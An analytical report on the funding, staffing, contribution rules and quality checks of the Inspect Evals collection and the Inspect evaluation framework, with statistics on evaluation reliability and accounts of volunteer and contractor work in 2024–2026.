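If the 5% limit means percentage points and the original score is exact, a faithful copy would fail the check about 32% of the time. A copy with a fault that lowered its score by 8 points would pass about 27% of the time. With 1,000 questions, the faithful copy would almost never fail, and the faulty one would pass about 3% of the time.

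Running the same questions repeatedly helps less. The team's method for choosing the number of repeats was to run a model ten times on 100 random questions, then separate the variation between repeated answers from the variation between questions. Repeats reduce only the first kind. For n questions with K runs each,

variance of the average score = (variance between questions + variance within questions / K) / n.

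If the variance between questions is 0.15 and the variance within them is 0.10, running each question ten times instead of once costs ten times as much but reduces the standard error only from 5 points to 4.

The team had to repeat its manual tests whenever an implementation changed. Abbas and colleagues describe this as a substantial overhead and wanted to automate it. At $100 per evaluation, one round of tests on 120 evaluations would cost $12,000, not counting the work of reading the logs. Tests of agents could be even harder to check, because a model might fail every task in a small sample, and someone then had to work out from the logs whether the model lacked the skill or the sandbox was broken.

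Abbas and colleagues conclude that the cohorts increased contributions while maintaining quality, but they give no error rates or counts of volunteers who stayed. At least one volunteer, Matt Fisher, was a clear success. He joined in July 2024 and became the project's main senior engineer, on a paid contract, in January 2025. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, paid for the coordination of the volunteers, while the UK AI Security Institute paid for development and maintenance. This funding is better than a grant for new features alone, but every evaluation a cohort finished added to the maintenance work that remained after the volunteers left.

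### The staffing shortfall of autumn 2025

Users and contributors had complained about slow replies, so the team set response targets, which contributors endorsed. It aimed to give pull requests a first response within three days and follow-up responses within 24 hours. It also aimed to respond to bug reports within three days, usually with a fix. The team tried to keep some time free for important users, who occasionally needed help within about 24 hours.

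By September 2025 the number of users and contributors had been rising for months, and much of the extra work was reviewing pull requests. The team asked the UK AI Security Institute to raise its funding from 1.5 full-time equivalents (FTE) to 3.0. The institute instead cut it to 1.2, because its budget was tight and the new contract had to include 20% value-added tax.

Arcadia Impact calculated from past data that it needed at least 68 hours of software engineering to meet its targets more than 80% of the time. It expected to have fewer than 45, or 66% of the minimum. These are almost certainly hours per week, though it didn't state the period. At 37.5 hours a week, a common full-time schedule in Britain, 1.2 FTE is exactly 45 hours. The working hours listed for the six team members also total 109 to 133 a week, close to the 3.0 FTE that the team wanted.

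| Staffing | FTE | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new contract | 1.5 | 56 |
| Requested | 3.0 | 112.5 |
| Paid for by the new contract | 1.2 | 45 |
| Engineering needed to meet the targets | 1.8 | 68 |

The 68-hour figure left out growth in demand and urgent requests, so the real shortfall could have been larger. But it covers the time needed to answer promptly, which in the load model is more than the time needed to keep up. With 45 hours, the team might have handled everything more slowly, or the backlog might have kept growing. Arcadia Impact thought pull requests and unresolved bugs would probably build up, but it didn't publish the number of requests or the time each one took, which would be needed to check this.

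Even the old 1.5 FTE was less than 68 hours a week, yet contributors praised the replies they got. Jay Chooi, a member of a Harvard student group, wrote that reviews usually came within 24 hours. Anthony Duong, who also maintains SAELens, said that maintainers had reviewed five of his six pull requests within three business days. That is 83%, just above the target, though six is a tiny sample. Arcadia Impact had often paid contractors out of its own budget, which may explain how the team reviewed code quickly with too few funded hours.

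Arcadia Impact had asked for these statements to support its funding request, so people with complaints probably had less reason to write one, though it included every statement it received. The praise could also be consistent with the earlier complaints, if the targets had worked and the team was now afraid of losing that progress.

The staffing figures come from the same funding request, and some are hard to reconcile. The institute's contract paid £53,000 for 1.2 FTE from September to November. The team asked for another $50,000, which would bring the total to £90,000 and pay for about 3.0 FTE. At the contract's rate, £90,000 would pay for only about 2.0 FTE. Management costs that don't rise with each engineer might explain the difference, but there is no breakdown.

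Arcadia Impact also warned that without the money it might have to cut engineering so far that most reviews and bug fixes would nearly stop. That is much worse than having two thirds of the necessary hours. It said it could instead keep the engineers and cut leadership, which would have left less time to coordinate with users and look for funding.

The team raised the full $50,000 on Manifund as bridge funding while it looked for a wider range of funders. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, gave $10,000 but thought the project deserved hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars from a large funder. Neel Nanda, who had also helped pay for TransformerLens, contributed the last $20,000 and agreed that a larger funder should take over. They were right, because the work is ongoing and the grant covered only three months of it.

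The proposal is good evidence that the team expected to have too little engineering time, but none of the maintainers says in it that they are exhausted or want to leave.

### The contribution rules of 2026

When Allaire announced Inspect Evals in November 2024, community contributions were central to it. Eighteen months later, the project stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Contributors now keep each evaluation in their own repository and add an entry to the Inspect Evals Register, which lists where to find it and how to run it.

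| Date | Change | Reason the maintainers gave |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2026 | No code for new evaluations; Register opens to them | Dependency conflicts, and quality checks that didn't scale |
| After 8 May and by 25 September 2026 | Pull requests only from approved contributors | None |
| By 25 September 2026 | Generality Labs listed as maintainer | None |

Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains the May change. By then the collection had more than 120 evaluations, divided into over 200 tasks that users could run separately. An evaluation should give the same result next year as it does today, and the simplest way to achieve that is to fix the version of every package it uses. But if one evaluation needs version 3 of a package and another needs version 4, they can't both run in the same installation.

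This problem grows faster than the collection. Ten evaluations form 45 pairs that could conflict, while 120 form 7,140. Most pairs won't conflict, but any update may create a new conflict. Extra staff could have fixed more of these conflicts, but each new evaluation would still have made the next one harder to add. With the Register, users install each evaluation separately, so updating one can't break another.

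The second reason is more closely connected to workload. Users wanted accurate evaluations, which required thorough checks, but making every contributor pass those checks discouraged people from sharing their work. The maintainers also wrote that this requirement wasn't a scalable way to help users find suitable evaluations. They compared their decision with that of Helm, a tool for installing software on Kubernetes, which replaced its central collection with a list of separately maintained packages because the collection had also grown too large. Given the figures from 2025, a shortage of reviewers may well have contributed to the change, but the maintainers' explanation is mostly about design.

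The limit on pull requests came later. When the maintainers updated Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* after the May change, they still welcomed bug fixes from the community and told people to expect a review within a couple of days. The limit was in place by 25 September, when the UK AI Security Institute released *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026).

Other projects have restricted contributions because of AI slop, and that might be the reason here too. The guide's rules on AI only weakly support this guess. The maintainers encouraged people to use coding agents if a person reviewed and tested the code. They also asked contributors to answer human comments themselves, because they did not want to converse with an unlabelled AI. They may have been tired of such replies, or may just have wanted to prevent them. Security is another possible motive for the restrictions, since evaluations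 run code on users' machines.

Asking users for logs instead of fixes saves the maintainers from reviewing bad code but gives them more problems to diagnose, so their workload could rise or fall. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, another open-source tool for testing language models, still welcomes outside contributions in its contribution guide, which requires newcomers to accept a licence agreement.

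The reason for the move from Arcadia Impact to Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, is even less clear. The explanation of the Register already mentions a template that Generality Labs maintained, so the organization was probably involved by May. A funding problem, a spin-off or a new strategy could explain the move, but no public evidence favours one over the others.

### Who checks quality now

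The maintainers are still responsible for the evaluations already in the collection. For those on the Register, they have passed most of the checking to authors and users, and they now recommend the standards they used to enforce.

Someone who wants to list an evaluation fills in a short file that points to a fixed version of the code. According to the Register guide from Inspect Evals, automated checks then confirm that the file has the right format, that the repository is public, that the chosen version exists and that the evaluation isn't already listed. Nobody can override these checks. For a new entry or a significant change, Anthropic's Claude also reviews the code. It checks that:

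- each listed task exists and has the parts it needs to run;
- the description matches what the code does;
- the code doesn't mine cryptocurrency, steal passwords or let a model run commands outside a proper sandbox.

If Claude objects, the author can fix the problem or appeal, and a maintainer can overrule the objection. This is a sensible way to save time on dull work, such as checking that a function exists. But none of the required checks involves running the evaluation and comparing its score with published results, so a listed evaluation could pass them all and still give scores that are 10 points too low.

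Authors are expected to explain in their own documentation how they validated their evaluations. The maintainers also planned to show how well each evaluation follows their standards and let users decide how much that matters. A government institute may have staff who can make that judgement, but a student who picks an evaluation from the list may assume that someone has checked the scores because it is listed.

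The fixed version protects users from changes they don't know about, but a repair doesn't reach them through the Register until someone updates the entry. If the author has graduated and stopped answering, the maintainers of Inspect Evals probably can't change the original code. They would have to copy it, remove the entry or leave the fault in place. The Register solves the problem of one crowded package partly by creating many small projects, some of which will depend on a single researcher.

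### Apollo Research and the demand on Inspect

A separate team from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs develops Inspect, the framework that runs these evaluations. Inspect's users include groups that once maintained their own frameworks.

Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why the company gave up the framework it had used to run tens of thousands of tests. Apollo wanted to avoid duplicating other people's work and to share evaluations without rewriting them. It also expected Inspect to gain features, such as secure sandboxes, that would take Apollo months to build alone. Its main worries were that moving its existing evaluations might take weeks, that it would lose control over design, and that progress would be slower on features that mattered to Apollo but might not matter to Inspect's maintainers.

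The trial eased the last worry. Apollo often got answers to complex questions within minutes or hours, and the Inspect team added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. This is strong praise from a demanding user, but it also shows that the Inspect team was now handling questions that Apollo's engineers would once have settled among themselves.

This is probably a good trade for the field as a whole. Suppose ten organizations each use half an engineer to maintain a framework, for a total of five engineers. If a shared framework needs three, the field saves two. But someone has to pay those three to work on the same project, and each of the ten organizations may see only that it has saved half a salary. Apollo did plan to contribute in return, including help with configuration and type safety, which catches certain programming errors early.

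Husain (2025), in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, reports that Anthropic, DeepMind and the developers of Grok had also adopted Inspect. Each of these companies could easily pay for an engineer, but they could also send a lot of requests. Apollo expected the team to keep maintaining Inspect for at least a few years. If the team stopped, all these users would lose that maintenance at once.

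Development shows no sign of slowing. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* came out on 20 May 2026, and Inspect's *Changelog* (2026) lists version 0.3.287 under 31 October. That is 63 version numbers in 164 days, or about one every two and a half days. In the October version, an agent that reaches its limit while working through a sandbox no longer ends the whole test item. Anyone comparing scores from before and after that fix needs to know which version produced them.

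Inspect's rapid changes also affect Inspect Evals. Between late September and late November 2026, the Inspect Evals maintainers raised the oldest supported version of Inspect from 0.3.261 to 0.3.285. When a framework changes quickly, users get repairs sooner, but people who maintain evaluations have to keep checking that their code still works with it.

### An unpaid contributor

Duong, the contributor who praised the quick reviews, has done some of the work on Inspect. He had planned to work on it full-time for a few months, partly to see whether the job suited him and to build a career in evaluations. Hobbhahn gave him $10,000 for each of the first two months while they discussed longer-term funding.

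Duong ended up working for seven months. In an update from around March 2026, he wrote that he had been unpaid for the past five months and asked for a third $10,000 to cover the next month. The $20,000 comes to about $2,900 a month over the seven months, compared with the about $15,000 a month he said he could earn in industry.

By then the maintainers had merged 56 of his pull requests: 28 in Inspect, 25 in Inspect Evals and three in related projects. He had added support for letting Google's Gemini control a computer, a way to edit scores, and a connection to evaluations written for another framework. Meridian Labs based parts of two packages on his code. When he was waiting for someone else or had nothing planned, he worked through open issues in Inspect Evals, which helped a team short of engineers.

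Duong's case is a clear example of insecure funding. Two $10,000 grants paid for less than a third of the time he worked, and the project would have lost his help if he had taken another job when the money ran out. His case doesn't sound like burnout, though, because he wrote that he really wanted to continue.
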